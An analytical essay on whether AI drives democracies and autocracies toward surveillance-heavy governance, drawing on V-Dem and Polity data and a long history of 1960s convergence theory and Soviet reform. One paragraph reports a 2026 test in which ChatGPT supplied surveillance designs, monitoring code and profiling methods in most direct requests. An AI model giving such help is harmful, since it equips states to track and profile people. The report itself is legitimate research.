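# Does Advanced AI Push Democracies and Autocracies Toward the Same Surveillance-Heavy Government?

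## What would count as political systems becoming alike

Every modern state monitors its population to some degree, but democracies and autocracies have differed in how much they do so and in whether anyone can make them stop. Since the late 2010s, a number of writers have argued that artificial intelligence is reducing this difference. They reason that AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and analyse, which tempts every government, elected or not, to use it for control. If they are right, both kinds of state are heading for surveillance-heavy governance, meaning routine reliance on the mass collection and analysis of personal data to police, administer or control a population.

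The argument resembles convergence theory, the 1960s claim that industrial technology would make capitalist and communist societies increasingly alike. The American commentator Thomas Barnett revives that theory in *The Singularity's Third Way*. He expects both the United States and China to become a "developmental-security AI state", with government power and private technical capacity tied more closely together, but he expects the two to remain distinct, with China's version party-led and preoccupied with order and America's commercial and litigious. *Capitalist Disruptions and the Democratic Retreat*, a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, uses the label "reverse convergence" because earlier thinking assumed that other countries would come to resemble the West. Feldstein's *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy* (2019) argued early on that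 even governments with strong rule-of-law traditions were finding the new monitoring tools tempting to abuse.

People disagree about whether governments tempted to expand surveillance will hold back. Those who expect convergence emphasize structural pressure, an incentive that technology, cost or rivalry creates for governments whatever their ideology. Sceptics emphasize institutional constraint, meaning a court, legislature, regulator, free press or election that can stop or punish a government's use of surveillance.

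### What AI adds to older surveillance

Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks or profiles people automatically, including face recognition, linked databases and language models that read messages. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), AI changes the scale, precision and cost of surveillance. Governments could always follow a few people closely at great expense, but software lets them watch a great many people all the time.

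Face recognition is the clearest case. Without it, someone has to watch the camera footage. The software turns each face into a string of numbers and compares that string with those on file, so police can identify people in a crowd while the crowd is still there.

Records that a state already holds become more revealing when software joins them. A number-plate sighting or an electricity bill reveals little by itself, but matched to one person, such records begin to show where that person goes and when the house is empty. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a police platform in China's Xinjiang region that combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority. Some of this matching needs no secret sources. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) imagines an American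 crackdown in which federal agencies match protesters' public posts against lawfully bought bulk datasets. Someone who once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service has already tied that account to a name. Ball's point is that such matching is already possible and legal.

Interpreting text took longest to automate. A keyword filter can search millions of messages for a word, but it misses irony, slang and context, so agencies that wanted to know what people meant had to employ readers. Language models can now do much of that reading and summarise it. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 investigation focused on the United Kingdom, quotes a 2024 statement by intelligence chiefs that AI was helping with work from summarisation to picking out key information in masses of data. Because the agencies work in secret, the investigation relies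 for much of the rest on leaks, procurement notices and policy documents.

Chatbots will also help people design surveillance systems. In tests for *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests (60%), with help that included infrastructure designs, monitoring code and methods for profiling individuals. A request for a real-time face-recognition set-up covering 500 camera feeds looks like ordinary engineering. The tests did not measure how many police forces have made such requests, and the paper notes that the risk has received little empirical attention.

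*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as one layer on top of biometric databases, internet filtering, device tracking and payment systems, to which it adds "speed, scale, and adaptive capacity". In China, that layer also sits on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which a government does not get by buying the software.

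The phrase "advanced AI" covers both the face-recognition systems of the 2010s and the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The World Bank describes the same progression, from AI that makes predictions, to AI that generates content, to AI that carries out complex tasks by itself. Most of the measured evidence about governments concerns face recognition and similar tools. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, an index of use in 176 countries, dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The evidence on language models consists of capability tests, leaks and official boasts. The older evidence may well understate the present pressure, since newer systems do more for less money, but that is an extrapolation. The sophistication of the model is also not always what matters. In Xinjiang, according to Sania and colleagues,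 advanced computer vision fed a system that picked people for detention by simple fixed rules.

### Two scales for sorting countries

Judging whether democracies and autocracies are growing alike requires a way to tell them apart. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Regimes of the World, a measure built on V-Dem's data, sorts countries into four types. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts the countries of each type as follows.

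| Regime type | What defines it | Countries, end of 2025 | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom of expression and association, and elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | Russia, India |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | United States, United Kingdom |
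| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Germany, Japan |

Nord and colleagues find 13 democracies and 8 autocracies so close to the line between the two categories that measurement error could have misplaced them. The true number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95. Countries also change categories. The world had 45 liberal democracies in 2009, and the United States stopped being one in 2025 after more than 50 years.

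The other scale is the Polity score. The Polity Project rates a country's governing institutions from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (consolidated democracy). The score has six components, which cover how leaders come to power, what limits them once there, and how open political competition is. Countries at −6 or below are autocracies, countries at +6 or above are democracies, and the mixed regimes in between are "anocracies". *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly higher cutoff for democracy. It classifies a country as a mature democracy if it scores at least 7, and as a weak democracy if it scores below that but still has some democratic institutions.

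Polity's public data stop in 2018. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs the project, lost its US government funding in 2020 and has withheld most updates since. But it has published a score of 0 for the United States as of 20 January 2025, and it no longer considers the country a democracy. V-Dem classifies the United States as an electoral democracy, near the upper edge of that category. So whether a finding about "democracies" includes the United States depends on the scale and the year.

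### Tools, rules and uses

States can become alike in the surveillance tools they have, in how they use them, or in the rules that limit them. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a state can put the same tool to a new use. The World Bank reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel used its existing counter-terrorism phone-tracking technology on people who might have caught the virus, and legal challenges over the rules followed.

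Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating similarity in tools, uses or rules as evidence of similarity in the others. The Carnegie Endowment states that its index does not distinguish legitimate from unlawful uses. A country whose police search for murder suspects under a judge's supervision can therefore appear beside a country whose police search for demonstrators. The index is a good count of tools, but whether governance is surveillance-heavy depends on how governments use them. Comparing rules requires similar care, since two data-protection laws can share most of their wording while only one exempts the police.

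### A shrinking gap, or two rising lines

The standard definition of convergence comes from the 1960s theorist Clark Kerr, who described it as societies growing more alike in their "structures, processes, and performances". Knill (2005) reports broad agreement on that wording, but it is too loose to test without specifying a measure, a set of countries and a period of time. Two kinds of political system converge if the gap between them on that measure shrinks over that period. If both move in the same direction but the gap stays the same or widens, the movement is parallel.

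On a hypothetical index of state surveillance that runs from 0 to 1, the average democracy rises from 0.05 to 0.10 over ten years, and the average autocracy rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Surveillance has doubled in the democracies, but the gap between the two kinds of system has grown from 0.45 to 0.60. This is parallel movement, in which both rise without becoming more alike.

The gap in points is a better guide than the ratio to how alike the systems are now, because it measures the difference in the level of surveillance people live under. The democracies are catching up in proportion, since the autocracies began with ten times their score and ended with seven times. If both growth rates held for long enough, the scores would become equal, but that is a forecast about later decades.

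Some measures show convergence just because they have an upper limit. One example is the share of countries that own at least one face-recognition system, which cannot exceed 100%. Once every autocracy has a system, each democracy that buys its first one narrows the gap, even if the autocracies have meanwhile gone from one system each to a thousand.

Reclassification can also hide convergence. Suppose that at the end point of the example, nine democracies score 0.05 and one scores 0.55, for an average of 0.10, while ten autocracies average 0.70. If V-Dem then moves the democracy at 0.55 into the autocratic group, the democratic average falls to 0.05 and the autocratic average to about 0.69. The gap widens from 0.60 to about 0.64, although no country's surveillance has changed. V-Dem's definition of a liberal democracy includes limits on the executive and protection of civil liberties, and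 heavy surveillance tends to weaken both. A liberal democracy that fully adopted surveillance-heavy governance would therefore probably lose the label, and the averages would no longer show its convergence. Keeping each country in its starting group avoids this problem.

Even if the gap really shrinks, that would not be enough to support the claim about AI, because autocracies could have eased off. The claim is true only if democracies have moved toward heavier surveillance and AI is one reason they did. The second condition is hard to check while many countries are becoming more autocratic (Nord and colleagues count 44), because some governments may set out to weaken their courts first and buy the cameras afterwards.

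### What each kind of evidence would have to show

- Theoretical arguments would have to identify a pressure that acts on all governments and then explain why democratic institutions fail to hold it back. An argument that stops at the temptation predicts parallel movement just as readily as convergence.
- Counts of adoption would have to cover the same countries at several dates, and record how heavily each one relies on its systems. A single year's count cannot show a gap closing.
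- Trade data would have to show mature democracies buying surveillance AI at rates that approach those of autocracies and weak democracies. They would also have to allow for home production, since a country that makes its own tools has little need to import them.
- Studies of effects would have to find similar results under both kinds of government, for instance that the tools damp down protest in democracies too. A result from China alone establishes what the technology can do in China.
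- Comparisons of laws would have to find the limits on the state itself growing more alike, including the exemptions for police and intelligence agencies, and find courts enforcing those limits to a similar degree.
- Reports on systems in use would have to show similar uses against similar people, with similarly little chance of redress, and show that the cases are typical. Sania and colleagues found that systems in democracies and autocracies share features that enable authoritarian practices, such as joined-up databases and weak checks on users. But they chose six systems, partly for the amount of public information about them, and left the features that might prevent abuse to future work.

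## What 1960s convergence theory predicted, and why

Convergence theory replaced two older beliefs. Until the 1930s, according to Ritter (1972), in *Konvergenz der Wirtschaftssysteme*, capitalist and communist writers mostly expected the other side's system to collapse from its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, many held that markets and central planning could not mix. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought a mixture would work worse than either and would lead to serfdom, as the title of his book *The Road to Serfdom* indicates. By the 1960s, a growing number of economists and sociologists thought each system was adopting what worked in the other and improving as a result.

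This became easier to believe after Stalin died in 1953, when the Soviet government closed labour camps, curbed the secret police and allowed some criticism. In *Political Power*, a comparison of American and Soviet politics, Brzezinski and Huntington (1964) write that believers in convergence saw this thaw as the start of a lasting change that industrialisation had made inevitable, rather than a pause before more terror.

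### Forecasts and hopes

The economists wrote about firms and planners. In his 1961 article *Do Communist and Free Economies Show a Converging Pattern?*, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen answered the title question cautiously. Ritter reports that by 1965 Tinbergen had dropped this caution and argued that the aims of East and West were drawing together, that only one economic structure could be the best for those aims, and that both sides would therefore move to it. The American economic historian Walt Rostow described industrialisation as a fairly fixed path that every country follows. The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith concentrated on the West in *The New Industrial State* (1967).

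The sociologists were more interested in the society that grows up around the factory. Clark Kerr and three co-authors set out a "logic of industrialism" in *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960). According to the encyclopedia article *Convergence Theories*, they listed features that any industrial society would share, whatever its politics. Technology changes quickly and workers have to retrain. Schools and universities expand, especially in science, engineering and management. People move to cities, jobs become more specialised, and government grows to provide services and administer a "web of rules". The French sociologist Raymond Aron similarly treated the Soviet and Western economies in his lectures as two versions of one industrial type.

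Other writers cared more about whether convergence should happen than whether it would. Pitirim Sorokin, a Russian-born sociologist at Harvard, argued in a 1960 article that capitalism and socialism were both "very defective" and hoped their convergence would produce a better, "integral" order. *Shestidesyatniki Economics, the Idea of Convergence, and Perestroika* (Zweynert, 2019) treats this as a separate, normative theory. Sorokin wanted politicians to act on it, and in May 1961 he sent President Kennedy a letter and a reprint, which Smith (2020), in *Sorokin letter to President Kennedy*, identifies as probably the same article.

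The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov gave the normative version its largest audience. His essay *Reflections on Progress, Co-existence and Intellectual Freedom* circulated illegally in Russia from April 1968, and the *New York Times* printed it that July. He lost his security clearance the same summer. In extracts published by the Council of Europe, Sakharov argues that a divided world multiplies the danger of nuclear war, famine and pollution, and that only a rapprochement of the two systems can remove it. *Sakharov's Alternatives* (Yankelevich 2011) quotes him still saying in 1980 that a converged society "ought to come about". Events can't refute a claim about what ought to happen, but the 1968 essay also predicted that between 1980 and 2000 convergence would reduce the differences in social structure, promote intellectual freedom and lead to a world government.

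The versions overlap, and Zweynert warns against separating them too sharply, since Galbraith also had political aims. But the economic and sociological versions matter most for testing the theory because they include a mechanism.

### From complicated machinery to a middle position

Galbraith (2007), in a later edition of *The New Industrial State*, starts with industrial technology. A new car model requires a great deal of capital, along with engineers and other specialists, and the company must commit to making it long before it reaches the showroom. Only a large organisation can raise the money and assemble the skills. Because a wrong guess would be so expensive, the company cannot simply wait to find out what the market wants. Instead, he says, it uses its size to influence the prices at which it buys and sells, and it advertises to make people want the car.

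The state then takes over some of the risk. It pays for the most ambitious research or guarantees a buyer, often in the name of national defence, and it steadies total spending so that people can afford the product when it arrives. Galbraith concluded that the United States had, "in substantial part, a planned economy". He reported that in 1974 the 200 largest manufacturers, 0.1% of manufacturing firms, held two thirds of manufacturing assets, and that government services had grown from about 8% of American economic activity in 1929 to 22% in 1976.

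In convergence theory, ownership mattered less and less. Zweynert traces the idea to earlier writers on the corporation, such as Adolf Berle, Gardiner Means and Peter Drucker, who argued that production had become so complicated that managers were escaping owners' control. If salaried managers ran the big firms, it made less difference whether shareholders or the state owned them.

The Soviet economy started from the opposite end, with central planners setting targets in physical quantities. Körner (1970), in *Hypothesen über die Konvergenz von Wirtschaftssystemen*, reconstructs Tinbergen's reasoning. As an economy produces more kinds of goods and consumers grow more demanding, rough planning by quantity no longer makes the best use of resources. (Tinbergen thought unaided markets failed in the same way.) Planners therefore need better techniques and trained managers. Tinbergen believed this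 change was already under way, with communist governments tying pay to productivity, relying more on money as a measure of value, counting interest as a cost, and adopting statistical methods that their own ideologists had condemned as capitalist.

So Western firms and governments plan more, Soviet enterprises win more autonomy, and the two systems approach a middle position from opposite sides.

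Economists also had a mathematical reason to think that planning and markets could lead to the same result. According to Rosefielde's *Convergence Theory*, Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow were among those who showed this with linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. In a made-up example, a planner has 100 tonnes of steel. A tractor takes two tonnes and a bed frame takes one, and the planner values a tractor at 10 and a bed frame at 4. The best plan is 50 tractors, worth 500 in total, and one more tonne of steel would add 5. If firms can instead buy steel at 5 a tonne and sell both goods at the planner's valuations, a tractor costs 10 in steel and sells for 10, so they are willing to make it. A bed frame costs 5 and sells for 4, so no firm makes it. The firms make the same 50 tractors without being ordered to.

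A perfect plan and a perfect market produce the same result only if the planner and the consumers value goods alike. If the planner wants tanks and the public wants beds, the results differ. Tinbergen therefore needed the further premise that the aims of the two systems were becoming the same.

### From affluence to freedom

Up to this point the argument concerns economics. Brzezinski and Huntington set out how its supporters got from there to politics.

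Convergence theory rested partly on the claim that managers and workers who do similar jobs develop similar outlooks. In Brzezinski and Huntington's summary of the view, "industrial culture is the same in Sverdlovsk and Detroit". The theory held that people with similar cultures would eventually want similar political institutions.

Specialisation pushed the same way. The laws of physics and engineering do not change with the party line, so a government that wants working factories has to let physicists and engineers apply them without interference. Specialists also form interest groups that compete for resources. The Communist Party, which had imposed industrialisation on a country of farmers, would now have to broker deals between industries, professions and regions, much as Western parties do.

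Convergence theorists also expected affluence to weaken the Party. It could justify its monopoly of power as long as industrialisation demanded sacrifice, but it would lose that excuse once people had enough to eat and could buy refrigerators. Revolutionary zeal would also fade, as it already had in western Europe. Supporters of the theory pointed out that nearly all affluent countries were democracies. They thought that if Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, had managed to overtake the American standard of living, he would have ended communism.

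Convergence theorists also expected education and contact between East and West to bring the two systems closer together. Kerr and his co-authors expected industry to need ever more schooling, and Galbraith expected an educated Russian public to become more curious and win more freedom. Tinbergen thought people who learned to plan rationally would start to think rationally about everything else, which would weaken ideologies and make social relations more democratic. Travel and trade would spread techniques, and perhaps forms of organisation, between the two sides.

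The political half of the mechanism is weaker than the half about factories. A firm that organises production badly loses money, and a planned economy that does so falls behind. It is much less clear what a ruling party loses by refusing to share power, since the freedom engineers need to do their calculations is much narrower than the freedom to vote the government out.

### Five predictions

The theorists never agreed on a list, but their arguments imply at least these predictions:

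1. Ownership: who legally owns a large firm comes to matter less, since managers run it in either system. The Western public sector grows. In the East, on Rosefielde's reading of what Tinbergen's theory required, the state stops treating private ownership of business as a crime.
2. Planning: Western governments and corporations plan more of the economy. Soviet enterprises gain autonomy and respond to prices and profits, and the planners stop managing production by physical quantity.
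3. Welfare: Western states extend social insurance and the protection of workers. Communist states move resources from heavy industry to consumer goods, so that ordinary people on both sides live in more similar conditions.
4. Pluralism: professions, industries and other groups in the Soviet Union gain a voice of their own, and the Party becomes a mediator between them.
5. Political freedom: Soviet censorship and coercion keep receding as the country grows richer and better educated, and its political institutions come to resemble those of the democracies.

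Each prediction needs its own test. The sociologist Alex Inkeles complained in 1981 that early convergence theory lumped together parts of society that change at different speeds and sometimes in opposite directions. A country could decentralise its economy while strengthening its police, for example. Both sides were supposed to change on planning, but nearly all the change on pluralism and freedom was to come from the Soviet Union. Brzezinski and Huntington remark that the popular version assumed "a static America and a dynamic Soviet Union".

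In both convergence theory and today's claim about AI, technology puts structural pressure on governments. But most convergence theorists expected this pressure to make autocracies freer, whereas the AI claim is that it will make democracies more controlling.

A few people in the older debate worried about the darker outcome. Galbraith thought that people were becoming servants, "in thought, as in action", of the economic machine they had built, and he called it a comfortable servitude. Time's *Solzhenitsyn Resumes the Dialogue* reports that Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist, answered Sakharov that two societies with vices of their own might merge into one that was "doubly immoral". The economist Ota Šik made the point most directly in a later book, observing that a blend of the two systems could just as well combine the worst of both, with authoritarian rule in place of democracy.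 According to Rosefielde, Tinbergen's supporters trusted reason to prevent this in the long run. This was a hope about how people would behave, which the economics did not guarantee.

### What critics said at the time

The most common objection was that the theorists had reversed cause and effect. The British sociologist John Goldthorpe argued that politics shapes a society's class structure and does not merely reflect it. A ruling party could decide how much a miner or a doctor earned, whereas in the West the market largely determined such differences. Two countries with identical machinery could therefore have quite different class systems as long as their politics differed. Goldthorpe later also accused convergence theorists of historicism, the belief that history moves toward a destination known in advance.

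*Convergence Theories* partly defends the theorists, arguing that many critics attacked a caricature. Kerr and his co-authors called their last chapter "Pluralistic Industrialism" and listed reasons why industrial societies would stay different, including existing institutions, culture, how early a country industrialised, and which industry dominated. This defence works, but the more weight the theorists gave to these sources of diversity, the less they were predicting.

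Time's *Convergence*, an essay from about 1970, also objected that industry had already coexisted with both liberty and tyranny. At the turn of the twentieth century, Britain had a parliamentary government and Germany an autocratic one. Detroit under Roosevelt and Essen under Hitler were both industrial cities. After the war, Japan grew rich as a democracy, while East Germany became the most technologically advanced country in eastern Europe under a rigid dictatorship.

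These cases rule out the simple claim that industry brings freedom. A defender could reply that the process takes time, and that Germany in 1900 or East Germany in 1970 was not yet affluent enough. That may be true, but unless the defender specifies a date or an income level, no counterexample could refute the theory.

Time did accept part of the theory. It thought capitalist countries were moving toward more planning and socialist ones toward more decentralisation, and that the two might come to share an economic model. But it expected their goals and values to stay far apart, on "separate but parallel tracks".

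Brzezinski and Huntington also expected each system to evolve without turning into the other. They warned Americans that it was bad logic and wishful thinking to assume a free society must be the stronger one. This warning weakens the case for convergence on freedom, because a government that can compete without liberalising has no practical need to liberalise.

Soviet critics objected on grounds of property and class. Seva Khavina, who wrote the earliest Soviet response in 1963, said the theorists confused the collective property of shareholders with property that belonged to all of society. Sergei Dalin, an economist at a Moscow research institute, conceded in 1965 that ownership and management had largely separated in Western corporations. But he insisted that managers and owners still formed one capitalist class, so class conflict remained. The objection has some force, since a manager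 who answers to shareholders is under different pressures from one who answers to a ministry. Zweynert notes that it also diverted attention from the awkward question of whether Soviet officials had escaped the control of the workers in whose name they ran the factories, as Western managers could escape the control of owners. Only underground writers drew that parallel.

Some of these refutations helped to spread the theory. In 1968 the economist Enokh Bregel quoted eleven lines of Galbraith on the convergence of industrial societies without immediately correcting them. Another economist, Viktor Cheprakov, recommended that Soviet industry borrow methods from large Western corporations. Readers used to looking for implied meanings understood, and the idea survived in this form until it influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the 1980s.

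Critics who agreed on little else accused the theory of determinism. Mark Mitin, a philosopher who had made his career under Stalin, organised a Soviet conference at which several speakers condemned it as "vulgar economism", the idea that technical progress alone changes society. Time reported that the American Kremlinologist Bertram Wolfe called it "vulgar Marxism". Miliband, a British Marxist who reviewed Galbraith's book in 1968, suspected that this determinism served a political purpose, because if industrialisation was already abolishing the differences between systems, there was no need to abolish capitalism.

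Ritter looked more closely at the reforms on which the theory relied. Decentralisation in the Soviet bloc, he found, mostly meant creating or strengthening a middle tier of industrial associations between the ministries and the factories. This was partly for political reasons, since the central authorities could supervise a few hundred associations more easily than many separate firms. The centre made fewer decisions itself, as in the Western model, but it could watch the economy more easily, which moved the economy away from that model.

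Ritter also rejected Tinbergen's idea of a single best economic structure, because a structure can only be best for some purpose, and choosing an economic order partly means choosing purposes. An economic order determines how far individuals may pursue their own ends and influences whether work itself is worth doing. Two countries would converge on one optimum only if they were at the same stage of development and agreed completely on their goals and how to rank them. Tinbergen did say that goals were converging, so the dispute is over whether he was right. Körner doubted that goals were converging even within a single country. He argued that as industrial societies grow richer, they become more varied and their citizens want increasingly different things.

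Körner also objected that convergence theory was hard to test, because its supposed laws of development were true by definition and its forecasts came with so many conditions that theorists could always explain why something had failed to happen. This is a fair criticism of Tinbergen's general statements about progress and rationality. It applies less to the five predictions above, since anyone could check whether Soviet law still banned private firms or whether the censors were still at work.

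## How the 1960s predictions turned out

The two systems existed side by side until 1991, so they could have moved toward each other as the theory predicted. Up to about 1980, Western democracies made many of the changes the theorists expected. The Soviet Union made few of the expected changes until 1986, then made many in the five years before it dissolved.

### Western ownership and planning

The public sector grew as predicted, for a while. Schuknecht (2020) estimates that about 10% of GDP passed through the hands of government in the late nineteenth century, 25–30% by 1960 and over 40% on average by about 1980. So in the two decades after Tinbergen's article, the state's share rose by roughly half. After that it more or less levelled off. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, reports an average of 42.6% in 2023, down from a pandemic peak of 48.3% in 2020. (The two sources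 may not average the same countries, so the small difference between 1980 and 2023 means little.)

However, a government can spend more without owning more, as when it pays pensions. Much of the growth in spending was of this kind. Social spending in OECD countries rose from 16% of GDP in 1980 to 21% in 2005, according to Jovanović Gavrilović in *Convergence Theory and the Possibility of a "Third Way"*. Meanwhile, Western governments had begun to sell the firms they owned. Zweynert reports that a Moscow journal opened a discussion of these sales in 1986, and that one contributor admitted they caused "theoretical discomfort" to people who had expected the Western state to keep expanding.

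The claim that ownership would stop mattering was also too strong. Jovanović Gavrilović accepts that management had separated from ownership in large companies, but argues that shareholders still made the final decisions.

Planning did spread in the West, but it differed from Soviet planning. After the war, France set up a commission to identify shortages and bottlenecks in advance, and Japan's trade ministry steered investment into export industries. These governments announced goals and used taxes, tariffs and subsidies to persuade firms to pursue them, whereas Soviet ministries told factories what to make.

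### Why Soviet reform stalled

For the East, the first two predictions depended on reforms like the one Soviet prime minister Alexei Kosygin launched in 1965. According to Baydakov and Mau's *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*, the government cut the number of centrally set targets by a factor of about 3.5, judged factories on sales instead of total output, and let them keep some profit for bonuses and investment. The economy grew by 3.5% to 5.5% a year under the next five-year plan, somewhat faster than before.

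But the state still set prices. Most dated from the 1940s and 1950s and did not reflect costs, so a factory's profit was a poor measure of how well it was run. Factories also needed central approval to spend their bonus funds. Not all managers wanted more freedom. In a survey of 250 Siberian directors working under the new system, fewer than 20% wanted to set their own prices, and only half wanted to make their own investment decisions. Private business remained a crime, apart from small household plots, which by 1973 supplied 62% of the country's potatoes and 47% of its eggs.

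In 1968 Czechoslovakia combined market reform with political liberalisation, and Soviet-led troops invaded. The episode made Soviet leaders warier of reform at home. In 1969 the official Anatoly Bachurin worked on a proposal to let large exporters deal directly with foreign markets. The foreign trade minister complained to the Politburo and called him "the Soviet Ota Šik", after the economist who had led the Czechoslovak reforms. A jump in oil prices then brought in enough money for Soviet leaders to put off reform for a decade and a half.

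Baydakov and Mau conclude that Soviet leaders abandoned market reform mainly because they feared it would erode the Party's power. On this account, the leaders agreed with the convergence theorists about where markets would lead. A theory of structural pressure therefore has to allow for rulers who foresee the pressure and resist it.

Other communist countries had similar trouble. Baydakov and Mau's *Reforms and their limits* summarises research by the economist Marek Dabrowski on "market socialism", in which state-owned or collectively owned firms trade in markets. Yugoslavia tried it from 1950 and Hungary partly from 1968, while Czechoslovakia, Poland and the Soviet Union experimented with parts of it. None of these attempts lasted, which Dabrowski attributes to the threat that independent firms posed to the Party's dominance. Jovanović Gavrilović cites a history of American–Yugoslav relations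 which concluded that Yugoslavia dropped its 1965 reform because the reform was working and successful firms had stopped consulting the Party committees.

### Similar welfare states, up to a point

The prediction about welfare was the most accurate. Mishra (1976), in *Convergence Theory and Social Change*, compared how Britain and the Soviet Union met the need for income security, medical care, education and housing as they industrialised. British spending on social services was only 1.9% of national income in 1890, but by the 1960s both states provided all four on a large scale. The Soviet Union spent 17.8% of its national product on health, education and income security in 1966–67, and including its heavily subsidised housing might have brought the total to over a fifth. Eight Western countries spent a larger share than the Soviet Union in 1963, not counting housing, so the Soviet level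 was fairly normal.

Mishra found little or no convergence outside state provision. Britain had extensive private and occupational welfare, and by 1967 65% of its male employees belonged to an occupational pension scheme. The Soviet Union had little of this, and the publicly owned share of its urban housing rose from just over half in 1923 to two thirds in 1950. Mishra regarded the private arrangements that remained as "survivals from the past". The Soviet state also paid no unemployment benefit.

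Mishra's comparison covers only two countries and stops around 1970. Mishra does check that Britain was close to the average of 20 Western industrial countries, although the United States was not. The method suits the question well because it compares each part of the welfare system separately.

Countries with similar totals can also have different institutions. The historian Chris Miller pointed out in a 2017 interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation that Soviet factories supplied their workers with flats, health care and schools. The United States could let its old industrial regions decline because a separate welfare state supported some of the people who lost out. The Soviet Communist Party could not close a failing factory without also shutting down the local welfare state.

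### Perestroika and convergence ideas

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and soon announced perestroika, or "restructuring". Several people around him had absorbed convergence ideas when Soviet economists could discuss them only by pretending to refute them. Zweynert places Gorbachev's main economic advisers, Leonid Abalkin, Nikolai Petrakov and Abel Aganbegyan, in the generation inspired by Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin in 1956. Alexander Yakovlev, often described as the intellectual architect of perestroika, had attacked theories of a "single industrial society" in print in 1972. After taking over a Moscow research institute in 1983, he assigned his staff John Kenneth Galbraith's work, and in 1990 he told *Pravda* that convergence was "an objective fact".

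Abalkin also drew openly on Galbraith. In December 1988 the two held a televised discussion in Luxembourg on whether capitalism and socialism would coexist or converge. The following July Abalkin published an article defending a "socialist market", which would combine market exchange with improved central planning. In it he quoted Galbraith to argue that modern industry still needed the state.

Gorbachev avoided the word "convergence" and once publicly distanced himself from it, though he later conceded that Sakharov's ideas had essentially preceded perestroika. The reformers also had other models, including Yugoslavia and the New Economic Policy, Lenin's partial return to markets in the 1920s. Whatever they had read, they had a pressing economic reason to act. Guriev notes in *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, a review of Miller's book on the Soviet collapse, that Soviet income per head fell from 38%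 of the American level in the mid-1970s to 31% in 1989. Convergence theory probably influenced the kind of reform they attempted, a mixture of plan and market, more than their decision to attempt reform.

A Soviet law of November 1986 allowed individuals to work for themselves. Another, in June 1987, gave state enterprises wide autonomy. A third, in December 1988, set up competitive elections to a new parliament, and the Party later gave up its constitutional monopoly on power. In December 1990 the Russian republic restored private property after a sixty-year break. Much of what the theorists had predicted for the East on ownership, planning and political freedom happened in those four years.

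The mixture failed. Managers now controlled their factories without owning them, so they had strong reason to raise wages and little reason to invest, and the state covered the losses. The government still held down prices while it printed money. By the first half of 1991, according to Baydakov and Mau, each rouble in circulation was backed by 18 kopecks' worth of goods. Guriev puts the budget deficit at 2% of GDP in 1985, 10% in 1990 and over 30% in 1991, but warns that the figures are disputed.

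### Pluralism and freedom

The prediction about pluralism partly came true. The theorists had expected Soviet industries and professions to become interest groups, with the Party as broker. Miller argues that defence, agriculture and energy did become powerful lobbies. Defence alone accounted for about 20% of industrial output and 75% of research and development. But these lobbies used their power to protect their subsidies and block reform, and Gorbachev could neither defeat them nor afford to keep paying them. Guriev finds this persuasive overall, but notes that the choice of those three groups rests on a single reference, and would add the Party apparatus, the KGB and the leaders of the fifteen republics. The republics mattered most in the end. After a coup against Gorbachev failed in August 1991, they took more power than he had offered them, and by December the Soviet Union had dissolved.

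Political freedom came partly for the reason the theorists gave. Baydakov and Mau write that an educated urban population, by then a majority, demanded political rights as a guarantee that economic reform would last. Gorbachev also wanted public support to protect him from conservatives in the Party, who had removed Khrushchev in 1964.

But the timing doesn't fit the theory, which predicted that affluence would make the Party's monopoly unnecessary. The Party loosened its control during a crisis, after income per head had grown by less than 1% a year for fifteen years and the Party could no longer deliver the living standards it had promised.

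### One side gives way

By 1990 few people in Moscow still defended a middle position between plan and market. Larisa Piiasheva had attacked it in a 1987 letter to a literary journal, arguing that an economy had to be one or the other because "one cannot be a little pregnant". In December 1990 Alexander Tsipko wrote in the leading economics journal that joining the two systems was like uniting ice and fire, and that the task now was to restore capitalism. For a few years Russian economists treated the free-market economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek as their leading authorities.

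The gap between East and West shrank after 1991, and on ownership it shrank enormously. This was convergence by the definition used here, but it did not happen for the reason the theory gave. The theory said that both sides would move toward the middle because the middle worked better. In the 1980s, however, Western governments were selling state firms, which took them further from the Soviet model, and the former communist countries then moved in the same direction much faster.

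The collapse encouraged a different convergence theory, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama's claim in *The End of History* that liberal democracy would become the universal and final form of government. Daunton (2023) calls this "an absurd claim in a moment of seeming triumph". The main reasons to agree with Daunton are China and Russia, which have not become liberal democracies.

### China and Russia

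China's reforms, which Deng Xiaoping began in the late 1970s, resembled the Soviet ones on paper, but they used a "dual track". A farm that had to deliver 100 sacks of grain to the state at a low fixed price still delivered them, so nobody who depended on cheap grain lost out, but it could sell anything beyond that at the market price. Gorbachev tried to copy this system. Guriev explains that it works only if everyone expects the government to enforce the quotas. If a factory doubts that its suppliers will deliver at the fixed price, it has to buy at market prices. It then has to sell everything at market prices too, and the planned track disappears. By the late 1980s the Soviet state was too weak to prevent this.

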